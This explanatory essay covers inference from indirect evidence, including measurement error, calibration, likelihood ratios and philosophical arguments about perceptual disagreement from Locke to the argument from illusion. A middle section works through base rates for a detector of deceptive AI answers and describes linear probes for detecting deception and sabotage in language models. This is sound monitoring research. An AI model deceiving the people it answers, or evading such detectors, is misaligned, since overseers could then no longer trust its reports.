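# Inferring Underlying Facts from Indirect Measurements

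## How indirect evidence supports a conclusion

Indirect measurement means learning about one thing by observing another, so there is always a gap between what the observer has and what the observer wants to know. A nurse learns a patient's temperature from a number on a display. Astronomers inferred the planet Neptune from the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. The senses also work indirectly, since a person who dips a hand into a basin learns about the water through a feeling in the hand.

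In all these cases, the *indication* is what the observer has directly, such as a sensation, a pointer reading or a score. The *target* is the fact or quantity that the observer uses the indication to find out.

Metrologists, who specialize in measurement, already use "indication" in a strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes it as a property of the instrument after the measurement, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object, for example that a stone has a mass of 20 grams, give or take 1, with a probability of 68%. The "20" on the display describes the scale, not the stone, though it is easily confused with the "20" in the claim. A feeling of warmth is related to the water much as the digits are related to the stone, though few people would call the feeling a measurement.

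### From target to reading and back

Put a bag of flour on a kitchen scale that has a spring inside. The flour presses down, the spring shortens and the pointer turns, so the target has affected the instrument. Other things affect it as well: the age of the spring, a sloping worktop, a thumb resting on the pan. Bell, in *The Beginner’s Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, traces uncertainty to the instrument, the item under measurement, the environment and the operator, among other sources. In symbols, the reading *y* depends on the target *x* and on the other influences *z*:

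*y* = *f*(*x*, *z*)

The cook knows the scale's reading, *y*, and must infer the weight of the flour, *x*. This requires one assumption about *f*, how far the pointer turns for a given weight, and another about *z*, that no thumb is pressing on the scale. If a thumb is pressing with the force of a 50-gram weight, 450 grams of flour will give the same reading as 500 grams of flour alone.

Professional measurement has the same structure, but more of the assumptions are written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a measuring rod, which changes length with temperature. Steel expands by about 12 parts per million for each degree Celsius. Suppose a maker marks off a one-metre steel rod at 20 degrees and a builder uses it at 40. The rod is then about 0.24 millimetres too long, so a plank that ends exactly at the one-metre mark is about 1,000.24 millimetres long. A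 builder who corrects for the expansion will report that length, while one who ignores it will report 1,000 millimetres. The two reports use the same indication and differ only in the relation they assume between the indication and the plank's length. The correction is also uncertain, because somebody had to measure how much steel expands with temperature.

Estler (1999) concludes in *Measurement as Inference* that measurement is a form of probable inference, or reasoning from incomplete information, and is distinct from deduction. He treats the result of a measurement as a probability distribution that shows how strongly the measurer should believe in each possible value of the target.

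### How readings go wrong

A scale may show 498 grams, then 503, then 500 for the same bag of flour because of random error. The JCGM, a joint committee of international bodies that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Its average over endless repetitions is generally assumed to be zero, so averaging several readings reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of *s*, the mean of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. For example, if *s* is 4 grams, the mean of sixteen weighings has a standard deviation of 1 gram.

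Now suppose that the cook put the flour in a 200-gram bowl and forgot to set the scale back to zero. Every reading is 200 grams too high, so the average of sixteen weighings is very steady but also 200 grams too high. This is systematic error, which shifts readings the same way each time, so averaging does not remove it. The JCGM definition also includes errors that vary predictably, as the steel rod's does with temperature. A cook who knows about the bowl can subtract its weight. But while the cook can see scatter by comparing the readings, comparing them does not reveal the bowl's weight, because it raises them all equally.

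A confound is a feature that varies together with the target and could produce the indication by itself. For example, a teacher who marks essays for the quality of their arguments might unknowingly give higher marks for neat handwriting. If careful pupils tend both to argue well and to write neatly, the marks will follow the quality of argument fairly closely, and the teacher will seem to judge it well. The marks might look just as good if the teacher judged only handwriting. More handwritten essays from the same pupils would not expose the problem, but typed essays would, because typing breaks the link between neatness and the quality of argument.

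Confounds are a particular problem when the fact to be inferred is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses a correlation between the time children spend playing violent video games and their aggression on the playground. The correlation alone does not establish whether the games make children aggressive, aggressive children seek out the games, or a third factor, such as bullying or parental neglect, leads to both.

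That last problem is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. Statisticians say that the answer is not identifiable. Underdetermination can arise even when the evidence contains no errors, as another example from the same article shows. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill is exact and rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Rereading the bill doesn't help, but a different kind of fact can settle the question. If the bag holds seven pieces of fruit, there are three oranges and four apples.

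Philosophers disagree about how widespread underdetermination is. On the strongest view, all evidence necessarily underdetermines every scientific theory. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, rejects that view as speculation based on an impoverished account of induction. The grocery bill example supports neither side, since it shows only that one piece of evidence leaves one question open.

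The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later provided a satisfactory explanation of the orbit.

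### How much one reading is worth

Evidence can support a conclusion to different degrees without proving it, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that support is. In *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short note for doctors, Deeks and Altman (2004) define it as the probability of a particular test result in people who have a disease, divided by the probability of the same result in people who do not. A result with a ratio above 1 is evidence for the disease, and a result with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

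Their example is smoking as a sign of obstructive airway disease, measured in pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking). Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 (28.4%) had smoked at least 40 pack-years, compared with 2 of 144 patients (1.4%) without it. The ratio of these percentages is about 20. Smoking between 20 and 40 pack-years was almost equally common in the two groups, at 16.9% and 16.7%, a ratio of 1.01. Knowing that a patient falls in this range therefore barely helps a doctor judge whether the patient has the disease. To judge how informative a sign is, one needs to know how often it occurs without the target as well as with it.

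A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence does not support either hypothesis over the other, so the choice between them is underdetermined. For example, if two baskets of fruit each cost $10, a bill for $10 is not evidence that the shopper bought one rather than the other.

To get from a ratio to a probability, one works with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

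odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Deeks and Altman start with a patient who has a 10% chance of having the disease, which is odds of 0.11. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20.4 gives odds of 2.27, or a probability of 69%. This figure is a little less precise than it looks, because only two patients without the disease had smoked so heavily. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 83, which gives probabilities from 36% to 90%.

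The same arithmetic applies to a detector that sorts an AI system's answers into honest and deceptive ones. Suppose it flags 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, and that 1% of all answers are deceptive. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90/5, or 18. The odds that an answer is deceptive are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18 to 99 after it, which is a probability of 18/117, or about 15%.

Out of 40,000 answers, 400 are deceptive, and the detector flags 360 of them. It also flags 5% of the 39,600 honest answers, or 1,980. A flagged answer therefore has about a 15% chance of being deceptive, which is much lower than many people expect. Most flags fall on honest answers because honest answers are far more common. If half of all answers were deceptive, a flag from the same detector would mean a probability of about 95%. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a deceptive answer as an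 honest one, and doctors conventionally treat a ratio above 10 as strong evidence. Here, a flag raises the probability of deception fifteenfold, from 1% to about 15%.

A second flag may add a lot of evidence or none. Suppose it comes from another detector with the same two rates, and that the detectors are independent among honest answers and among deceptive ones, so that within each group the second is no more likely to flag an answer that the first one flagged. (Across all answers, the flags will still tend to coincide, because both detectors respond to deception.) The odds then rise by another factor of 18, to 324 to 99, and the probability is about 77%. If the second flag instead comes from running the same program again on the same answer, with the same output guaranteed, it would follow the first whether the answer was honest or not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability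 stays at 15%.

Real pairs of detectors are often in between. For example, both might react to hesitant wording, so that among the answers the first has flagged, the second flags half of the honest ones and 90% of the deceptive ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and raises the probability of deception to about 25%.

| Evidence about an answer | Deceptive answers that fit it | Honest answers that fit it | Probability of deception |
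|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 400 | 39,600 | 1% |
| One flag | 360 | 1,980 | 15% |
| A second flag that repeats the first | 360 | 1,980 | 15% |
| A second flag with a partly shared fault | 324 | 990 | 25% |
| A second, independent flag | 324 | 99 | 77% |

In each of the last three rows, two detectors have run and both have raised a flag. Telling whether the figure should be 15% or 77% requires knowing how the detectors' mistakes arise.

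### Calibration, reference cases and null tests

The detector's rates of 90% and 5% come from calibration, which establishes how indications relate to the target. This usually requires reference cases, where the target's state is known independently of the instrument under test. Under the JCGM definition, one first relates known values to the indications they produce, then uses that relation to get a result from a new indication. For the kitchen scale, the known values are standard weights. For the detector, the reference cases might be 1,000 answers known to be deceptive, of which it flags 900, and 1,000 known to be honest, of which it flags 50. These rates apply to new answers only to the extent that the new answers resemble the reference cases. Finding reference cases before a trusted instrument exists is a further problem, which troubled the makers of the first thermometers.

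Calibration usually links an instrument's indication to a range of possible values rather than a single value. The JCGM vocabulary describes a diagram of this relation as a strip, and the strip's width at a given indication is the instrument's uncertainty.

A null test runs the whole procedure where the target is known to be absent, to see whether it still produces a finding. A simple example is checking that a kitchen scale reads zero before adding flour. The JCGM defines a similar concept in metrology, the *blank indication*, which is a reading from something similar to the object under study but assumed to lack the quantity of interest. A null test checks the analysis as well as the instrument, since a false finding can arise at any stage.

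Suppose the detector checks 1,000 answers, all of them honest. It will flag about 50, and anyone who took each flag for a deception would report about 50 deceptions when there were none. If the errors on different answers are independent, the number of flags typically varies by about 7 in either direction. A batch with 10 deceptive answers among its 1,000 would produce 58 or 59 flags on average, which is hard to tell from an all-honest batch with slightly more false flags than usual. The JCGM's *null measurement uncertainty* covers this region near zero, where it is unclear whether the target is too small to detect or the reading is only noise.

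### Language models, probes and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculations with adjustable settings, that developers train on text to predict how a passage continues. As the model processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a statement is false, from these activations. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, multiply each activation at a given layer by a learned weight, add up the products, rescale the sum and add a constant. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, not the language model, to raise the probe's output on transcripts that contain a falsehood and lower it on the others. The probe's output is the indication, the falsehood is the target, and transcripts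 whose status the researchers already know can serve as reference cases. Confounds are a concern here too. *Caught in the Act* (2025), which applied linear probes for deception to six models, included two checks on whether the probes had learned to detect deception or merely features correlated with it. Researchers also compare AI models by their answers, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's score is the indication, and some ability, such as skill at mathematics, is the target. The benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that ability.

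## Water that feels warm to one hand and cold to the other

If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a minute, then puts both into the same basin of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other. Philosophers have variously concluded from this and similar experiments that the water is neither warm nor cold, that it is warm for one hand and cold for the other, that nobody can know which it is, and that nobody ever perceives water directly. These conclusions can't all follow from the same disagreement, so each must depend on a further assumption.

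### Locke's explanation and Berkeley's argument

In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke explained the experiment by proposing that water consists of tiny particles, whose size, shape, number and motion belong to the water whether or not anyone perceives it. He called these primary qualities. He called colours, tastes and felt warmth secondary qualities, which he thought exist in a body only as powers to produce sensations that resemble nothing in it.

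Locke supposed that warmth in a hand is a motion of particles in the nerves. The particles of the lukewarm water move faster than those in the cold hand and slower than those in the hot one. The water therefore speeds up the motion in the cold hand, which feels warmth, and slows it in the hot hand, which feels cold. If the warmth and cold were really in the water, it would have to be hot and cold at once, which Locke thought impossible.

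On this account, a feeling of warmth corresponds to a gain or loss of motion in the hand, not to the amount of motion in the water. Ayers, a historian of philosophy, finds the explanation strongly reminiscent of the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi, who argued that sense impressions are always true. Each hand correctly feels a change taking place in it, but the person is mistaken to treat the feeling as a sign of the water's temperature alone.

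As with the kitchen scale, the indication depends on the target and on something else, here the temperature of the hand. Suppose the water is at 25 degrees, one hand is at 35 and the other at 15, and a person feels only the difference between hand and water. The water is 10 degrees cooler than one hand and 10 degrees warmer than the other. Real skin is more complicated, but even this simple version shows that conflicting feelings can be informative. Someone who knows where each hand has been can conclude that the water is cooler than the hot hand and warmer than the cold one, while either feeling alone would have set only one of those limits.

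The Irish philosopher George Berkeley put the same basin to a different use in *Three Dialogues Between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). Hylas believes in matter, while Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, does not. By the time they reach the basin, Philonous has persuaded Hylas that intense heat is a kind of pain, and that pain can exist only in a mind. Hylas still holds that moderate warmth and cold are in bodies just as we feel them. *Berkeley's Relativity Argument*, a set of notes on the passage, calls the assumption behind this the "as it appears" principle. Philonous's argument then runs roughly as follows:

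1. A body has whatever degree of heat or cold we feel in it.
2. The water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other.
3. So the water is both cold and warm at the same time.
4. Nothing can be both cold and warm at the same time.
5. So it is false that a body has whatever degree of heat or cold we feel in it.

The argument is valid, but it establishes less than Berkeley wants. Even if bodies do not have *every* degree of heat that we feel in them, they may still have some. Hylas could say that the water has one temperature and that at least one hand gives a wrong impression of it, if he had not already agreed with Philonous that there is no reason to treat some degrees of heat as real and others as unreal.

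Even after the basin argument, Hylas protests that it is absurd to say there is no heat in fire. Philonous responds by comparing a pin with a hot coal. Both damage the fibres of a finger. Nobody thinks that the pain of the prick is in the pin, so nobody should think that the sensation of burning is in the coal. Hylas concedes only after this second argument that heat and cold are merely sensations in our minds.

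In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley admits that arguments from variation in perception prove that our senses do not tell us an outward object's true colour, more than they prove that the object has no colour.

### Ancient arguments from disagreement

The pattern is much older than Locke. In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, a wind blows and one person feels cold while another does not. Socrates asks whether the wind is cold in itself or, as Protagoras held in the fifth century BCE, cold only for the person who feels cold. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus reports Protagoras's underlying theory that matter can be everything it appears to anyone to be, and that people grasp different things in it depending on their age, their health and whether they are awake. On this theory, two people who disagree about the wind have each noticed something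 that is there.

Later Greek philosophers generally took Protagoras to mean that whatever appears to anyone is true, not just true for that person. On that reading, a wind that feels cold to one person and not to another is both cold and not cold, which is a contradiction. There is no contradiction if the wind is only cold *for* one person and not cold *for* the other, just as a shoe can fit one person and not another.

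Democritus, who thought that everything consists of atoms moving in empty space, began from the same disagreements. Lee explains in *Democritus on knowledge and the senses* that he observed that a thing may taste sweet to one person and not to another, and that neither appearance is truer. But he was not a relativist, and he argued against Protagoras. He concluded, in a famous fragment, that sweet, bitter, hot, cold and colour exist by convention, and that in reality there are only atoms and void. On the reading in *Democritus and Secondary Qualities*, this covers every sensible quality, so Democritus did not anticipate Locke's division into primary and secondary ones.

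Democritus also held that the senses are a standard for knowledge, as Lee points out in *Democritus on appearances and perception*. If the evidence for atoms comes from what people see and feel, a theory that dismisses those perceptions threatens its own support.

Sextus was a Pyrrhonian sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, a sceptic of this school is skilled at finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument, which leads to suspension of judgement and eventually to tranquillity. The Ten Modes are materials for exercising this skill. The six that concern perception most directly fall into five groups according to what varies.

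| What varies | Modes | Examples that Sextus gives |
|---|---|---|
| The perceiver | 1 and 2 | Animals with different eyes presumably see things differently. Demophon, a steward of Alexander the Great, shivered in the sun and felt warm in the shade. |
| The sense organ | 3 | A painting seems to have depth when one looks at it but not when one touches it. |
| The perceiver's circumstances | 4 | The vestibule of a bathhouse warms people on their way in and chills them on their way out. Children perceive brighter colours than old people. |
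| Position and place | 5 | A square tower looks round from a distance. An oar looks bent in water and straight out of it. A dove's neck changes colour as the bird turns. |
| The medium | 6 | A body feels light in water and heavy in air. |

The other four Modes deal with the quantity of a thing, relativity in general, how often people meet a thing, and differences of custom and belief. Silver shows the effect of quantity, since it is white in one piece but its filings look black.

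The bathhouse example repeats the basin experiment with whole bodies instead of hands. Other examples are less reliable. Sextus says that people with jaundice see things as yellow, and philosophers repeated this for centuries. The classicist Myles Burnyeat checked and found that they do not, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected papers, *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy, Volumes 1-2*. The error does little to weaken the Modes, because there are plenty of genuine examples. In *Perceptual Variation and Relativism*, Morrison (2020) accepts that children and their grandparents see colours differently, and adds that colour perception varies widely even among people with healthy eyes.

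Sextus is willing to say how things appear, but not what they are like by nature, so he does not conclude that honey lacks sweetness or that the tower has no shape. A person who says that honey appears sweet may be making a tentative judgement about the honey or reporting an experience. Barney examines this distinction in *Appearances and Impressions*. If Sextus meant the tentative judgement, he would already be leaning towards a belief about the honey.

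### What each conclusion adds

All these arguments share two premises, here applied to the basin:

1. The water appears warm to one perceiver and not warm to another.
2. Nothing favours one of these appearances over the other.

The water feeling warm to one hand and cold to the other does not yet show what the water is like. Burnyeat discussed this gap in a 1979 lecture, *Conflicting Appearances*, which the British Academy published in 1981. He noticed that philosophers have often started from the premise that appearances conflict, but have drawn different conclusions from it. Some became relativists and others sceptics. Plato denied that perception could ever be knowledge, and the British idealist F. H. Bradley came to believe in a single Absolute behind all appearances.

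Part of the trouble is that "nothing favours" can mean either that no available evidence favours one answer over another or that no fact does. Suppose one clock in a room shows ten past three, another shows twenty past, and nobody there has any other way to tell the time. Nothing the people know favours either clock, but the actual time makes at least one of them wrong. It would be silly to infer that both clocks are right, or that there is no such thing as the time.

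Sextus can accept all of this, because suspending judgement requires only the rule that one should not accept an appearance if nothing one knows favours it over its rivals. Nothing he says rules out that the water is warm. Answering him requires a reason to favour one of the appearances, and he has arguments against the likely candidates. Morrison sets them out with the example of Jacob and his grandmother Sarah, who look at the same stone tile and see different shades of grey. Jacob is younger, but it is not clear why being younger, healthier or in the majority should make someone's perception the accurate one. Sarah cannot settle the matter by relying on her own perception, since its accuracy is part of what is in dispute. She also cannot find out the tile's true colour first, because she would have to perceive the tile to do so.

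If someone nevertheless offers a proof, Sextus Empiricus answers with the Five Modes of the later sceptics. One of them is infinite regress, in which every proof needs a further proof. Someone who tries to escape the regress must either assume something without proof or argue in a circle, and two other Modes address these cases.

This argument works well against someone who claims to have a final proof, but less well against someone who claims only that one appearance has better support than the other. If one hand has been in ice and the other in a pocket, most people would trust what they felt with the hand from the pocket, and they would have a reason, though it rests on other beliefs about ice and hands. The basin is a harder case because both hands have come from extreme temperatures. A third hand straight from a pocket would not settle it, since a slight difference in that hand's temperature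 would change how the water felt. A thermometer seems to solve the problem, but somebody first had to show that it deserved more trust than a hand.

Morrison agrees with Sextus that if only one of Jacob and Sarah sees the tile's colour accurately, we cannot know which, even though he believes, unlike Sextus, that science tells us a great deal about tiles and eyes. He finds this ignorance unacceptable, and takes that as a reason to look for a view on which both are right. In other subjects people easily tolerate such ignorance, such as not knowing which estimate of a distant galaxy's size is true. Whether colour is different is one of the main points of dispute. Someone who thinks colours are features of surfaces, just as size is a feature of galaxies, can reply that nothing guarantees that we can detect them exactly.

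Democritus's conclusion that the water is neither warm nor cold needs a much stronger premise than Sextus's conclusion does. One sufficient premise is that if the water were really warm, it would feel warm to everyone. It does not, so it is not really warm, and by the same reasoning it is not really cold. Burnyeat thought that philosophers are drawn to such assumptions because they picture perception as looking through a clear window, where the observer's condition does not affect the view. But a straight oar does not look straight to everyone, and few people would infer that it has no shape. Unless there is some reason to treat warmth differently from shape, the premise is too strong.

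A better argument for the same conclusion starts from Locke's theory. Locke explains both feelings by the motion of particles, without mentioning warmth of the kind that we feel. If particles and nerves account for everything, there may be no reason to believe that the water contains felt warmth as well. This is a serious argument, but it rests on what the theory explains. The disagreement between the hands is only one of the facts to explain, and the argument would be almost as strong if all hands agreed.

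Two objections apply whichever route is taken. Sextus complains that someone who says the tile has no colour claims to know something about the tile, which a sceptic should not allow. The other objection, which does not depend on scepticism, comes from several contemporary philosophers. They hold that the belief that objects are coloured is central to how we think and talk, and that we should give it up only for a strong reason. The question is then whether the physical explanation is a strong enough reason.

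Relativists about truth go in the opposite direction. Because nothing favours either appearance, they infer that both are equally true, each for the person who has it. The clocks show that this does not follow on its own. Relativists also need the premise that there is no truth about warmth beyond how things appear to someone. Protagoras held that whatever appears to a person is true for that person, and in the *Theaetetus* Socrates applies this doctrine to itself. Many people think the doctrine is false, so by its own standard it is false for them, and it is hard to see what Protagoras could say to change their minds.

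### Warmth and colour as relations

A less drastic way for both hands to be right is for warmth to be a relation between the water and a perceiver. The word "warm" is then like "nearby", which is incomplete until someone supplies a place. The water is warm to the cold hand and cold to the hot hand, and both are ordinary truths that anyone can accept, including a bystander who hasn't touched the water. The extra premise is that being warm consists in producing a certain sensation in a certain perceiver under certain conditions.

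Morrison calls any view on which both perceivers may be accurate "perceptual relativism", so his discussion covers relational accounts as well as Protagoras. To show their appeal, he imagines a hundred unmarked tubes that contain different amounts of mercury. In a warm room, the mercury rises to a different level in each tube, but it would be silly to ask which tube has the temperature right, because they register the same temperature in different ways. Human eyes and brains also differ in construction, so perhaps it is equally misguided to ask whose perceptual system gets the tile's colour right.

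The comparison depends on the tubes being unmarked, because a tube marked in degrees can give a wrong reading. The question about perception is therefore whether an experience is like a bare level of mercury or like a number on a scale, which already amounts to a claim about the object.

Jonathan Cohen has developed the relational account of colour in most detail. On his view, Sarah perceives the tile as having the property of causing dark-grey experiences in her in this context, Jacob perceives it as having the property of causing medium-grey experiences in him, and the tile has both properties. Morrison's first objection is that the account makes almost every colour perception accurate. In an illusion by Akiyoshi Kitaoka, two squares reflect light identically, but one looks darker because it lies on a lighter background. Cohen's account implies that the viewer makes no mistake, because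 each square does cause the experience the viewer has of it. Yet the viewer sees one square as darker than the other when it isn't.

Cohen answers that the mistake lies in thought. The viewer wrongly predicts that the squares would look different in some standard setting, perhaps against a plain white background, and the language community determines which setting counts as standard. Morrison objects that, on this view, animals without language or thoughts about standard settings could never be subject to a colour illusion. Whether a perception was an illusion could also change because people had changed how they talk. Above all, he thinks the error about the squares is in the seeing. The last point will not persuade someone who already accepts Cohen's view, but the point about animals is harder to dismiss.

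Morrison's second objection concerns colour constancy, the tendency of an object to look the same colour in different light. A grey ball with a lamp to one side looks grey all over, although its shaded half produces a different experience from its bright half. Cohen says that every part of the ball has the same set of dispositions, and that the viewer perceives this uniformity. The bright part, for example, would also cause dark-grey experiences if someone turned it into the shade. Morrison replies that there are presumably more than fifty such dispositions at every point on the ball, and that he finds nothing of the kind in his own experience. He seems to see one colour that stays the same, just as a page keeps its shape when someone rotates it.

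Morrison still holds that both Jacob and Sarah may be right. He thinks the problem comes from assuming that the colours people perceive in individual objects explain why they perceive one object as darker than another. He prefers the view that the comparisons are basic and explain how people perceive individual colours, much as a map gives a town's location by its relation to other towns. He can then say that a person who sees one of two identical squares as darker is mistaken, without having to say that either Jacob or Sarah is.

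Morrison writes about colour, but comparisons help with the basin too. Suppose there is a second basin at 30 degrees, and a person dips each hand in both, letting it return to its starting temperature in between. If people feel only the difference between hand and water, the basins feel 10 and 5 degrees cooler than the hand at 35 degrees, and 10 and 15 degrees warmer than the hand at 15. Both basins feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, but the second feels warmer than the first to either hand.

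### The argument from illusion

So far the dispute has been about which qualities the water has. A related argument is about what people are aware of when they perceive anything at all. It has persuaded many philosophers that people are never aware of water, sticks or tables.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell uses his own table as an example. Its colour looks different from different places, by artificial light, or through blue spectacles. Its shape appears to change as he walks round it, and a surface that looks smooth to the naked eye looks rough under a microscope. Russell thought it would be favouritism to pick one of the colours as the real one, so he denied that the table in itself has any one particular colour. He concluded that nobody is immediately aware of the real table, if there is one, and that people have to infer it from what they are immediately aware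 of.

The usual example is a straight stick that looks bent when it is half under water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) breaks the argument into steps, which come to this when applied to the stick:

1. It seems to the viewer that something is bent, although the stick is not.
2. When it seems to someone that something has a sensible quality, there is something directly present to that person which does have it.
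3. So the viewer is directly aware of something bent and is not directly aware of the stick.
4. The same account must apply when people see things as they are.
5. So they are not directly aware of ordinary objects in that case either, and therefore never are.

Most of the controversy is about the second step, which the philosopher Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle. According to this principle, whatever appears bent, brown or elliptical involves something that *is* bent, brown or elliptical. Some philosophers have thought this obvious. H. H. Price said that when a table appeared brown to him, it was quite plain that he was acquainted with an actual instance of brownness. C. D. Broad argued for the principle by asking why a round penny seen from an angle should look elliptical, and not some other shape, if nothing elliptical was before his mind.

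Broad reasonably asks why the penny looks elliptical rather than triangular, but its tilt and the laws of perspective explain this without an elliptical object. Someone who accepts that explanation may still want to know what the experience itself consists in, and the Phenomenal Principle is one theory about that.

The third step also has a gap, which French and Walters identified in 2018. If the viewer is aware of something bent, and the stick is not bent, then the bent thing is not the stick. But it does not follow that the viewer is unaware of the stick, because a person may be aware of two things at once. The argument needs the additional assumption that direct awareness of the bent thing excludes direct awareness of the stick, and its defender has to supply a reason for that assumption.

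The fourth step extends the result from illusions to all other perceptions. Its defenders point out that correct appearances change gradually into incorrect ones. As a plate tilts, it looks round, then slightly oval, then very oval, and the viewer never seems to switch from seeing one kind of object to seeing another. A. J. Ayer inferred that correct and incorrect appearances differ in degree, not in kind. This is suggestive, but gradual change does not rule out a difference in kind, since day turns into night without a sharp boundary.

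If every step holds, something has to be bent in the case of the stick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* explains that, on this reasoning, the bent thing must be mental, because the stick is not bent and investigators find nothing bent on or inside the eye. Philosophers call such mental things sense-data. Indirect realism is the view that physical objects exist and cause sense-data in us, and that we perceive the objects only by perceiving the sense-data, much as people watch a football match by looking at a television screen.

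The word "indirect" can mislead here. Seeing a cup depends on a chain of causes, including light, an image on the retina and activity in the brain. The retinal image is part of how we see the cup, but we don't see the image itself. A sense-datum, by contrast, would be something we saw instead of the cup, or at least before it. We can likewise learn about water through a feeling in the hand without the feeling being what we perceive.

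Sense-data also raise problems. When someone looks at a yellow cup, nothing in the brain turns yellow, so the yellow sense-datum seems to have no place in the physical world. Yet it must have physical effects, since seeing the cup makes a thirsty person reach for it. It is also unclear what it means for one sense-datum to be to the left of another when neither is in space.

The best-known objection is that if people perceive only sense-data, they cannot check their perceptions against the world. Calibration ordinarily requires reference cases, and there could be none for sense-data as a whole, because anyone who tried to compare a sense-datum with the cup itself would get only another sense-datum. Russell responded that physical objects are the simplest explanation of the pattern in sense-data. If he sees a cat in one corner and later in another, it is natural to suppose that the cat walked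 across the room while he was not looking. If the cat were only sense-data, it would have been nowhere in between, and it would be odd for it to have grown hungry in the meantime. Berkeley instead denied that matter exists and held that a cup is only a collection of ideas in some mind.

Direct realism, the view that we perceive the cup itself, has a smaller advantage here than its defenders sometimes claim. They admit that perception can go wrong, so a sceptic can still ask of each perception whether it is mistaken.

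### Replies to the argument

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin attacked the argument in lectures published as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). He saw nothing surprising in a straight stick sometimes looking bent, since nobody supposes that straight things must always look straight. The viewer sees a stick partly under water. If someone disguised a church as a barn, a visitor would see a church that looked like a barn, and we would not need to suppose that there was an immaterial barn as well. The argument therefore fails at the Phenomenal Principle, because something can look bent when nothing is bent.

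Austin also objected to the inference from illusions to ordinary seeing. A straight stick in water does not look exactly like a bent stick out of it, partly because the viewer can see the water. Even when two experiences are alike, they may be of different things. A piece of soap may look just like a lemon, but nobody concludes that someone looking at a lemon must be seeing soap, or some third thing common to both.

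This is a strong reply for sticks and tables, where an object is present that can mislead us, but it is less complete as an account of experience. Austin says that we see a straight stick that looks bent, and someone like Broad will still ask what it is for the stick to look bent. Adverbialists try to answer by changing the grammar. Saying that David Beckham has a beautiful free kick describes how he takes free kicks, not something he owns. In the same way, they say, a person who has a yellow experience senses in a certain manner, "yellowly", rather than having a yellow object in the mind.

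Intentionalists give a fuller account by comparing experience to belief or to a map. A map can show a bridge where there isn't one, and this doesn't require a ghostly bridge to exist. An experience can likewise represent the stick as bent although nothing is bent. The intentionalist therefore rejects the Phenomenal Principle, as Austin does, but keeps the idea that accurate and inaccurate experiences have something in common. They share their content, meaning the way they represent the world as being, and differ in whether the world is that way. This appeals to anyone who thinks of perception as a source of information, because an experience can then be correct or incorrect, as a measurement outcome can.

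Hallucinations make the differences between the replies clearer. Suppose a person has an experience exactly like seeing a churchyard in the snow, when there is no churchyard. By the definition of a hallucination, this person is not directly aware of a churchyard, so the argument no longer needs the Phenomenal Principle. If the same account must apply to someone who really sees a churchyard, then that person is not directly aware of one either. Austin's remark about sticks does not help, since there is no object to look different from how it is. An intentionalist can say that both people represent a churchyard and that only one does so correctly. But then the same basic kind of experience could occur with no churchyard there, and it is no longer clear in what sense the person who sees one is directly aware of it.

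Disjunctivists reject the assumption that the same account must apply to experiences a person cannot tell apart. An experience that seems to be of a churchyard either is awareness of a churchyard or merely seems to be, and these are different kinds of event even if the person cannot distinguish them. Without the assumption, the argument does not extend to ordinary seeing. Disjunctivism is strongest against the argument from hallucination, which relies mainly on that assumption. To maintain that someone looking at a stick in water sees the stick itself, a disjunctivist must also either reject the Phenomenal Principle or deny that awareness of a bent thing would exclude awareness of the stick.

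Critics of disjunctivism find it hard to see why brain activity that could produce the hallucination without a churchyard would not produce the same experience when there is one. A disjunctivist can answer that the activity may be enough for the hallucination but is only part of seeing, which also involves the churchyard. Even if that is right, the two people may be unable to tell by reflection which of them is hallucinating, and they will need other evidence, such as footprints in the snow, to find out.

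## A photographed dress seen in two colours

In an English shop in February 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale used her phone to photograph a dress she planned to wear to her daughter's wedding. The dress was blue with black lace, but her daughter, who had only the picture, saw it as white and gold. *What colour are your eyes?*, a 2019 lecture on the genetics of colour vision, adds that Bleasdale's partner also saw white and gold in the photograph, although he had seen the dress itself. A friend posted the picture online, and people around the world soon disagreed about the colours, sometimes while looking at the same screen.

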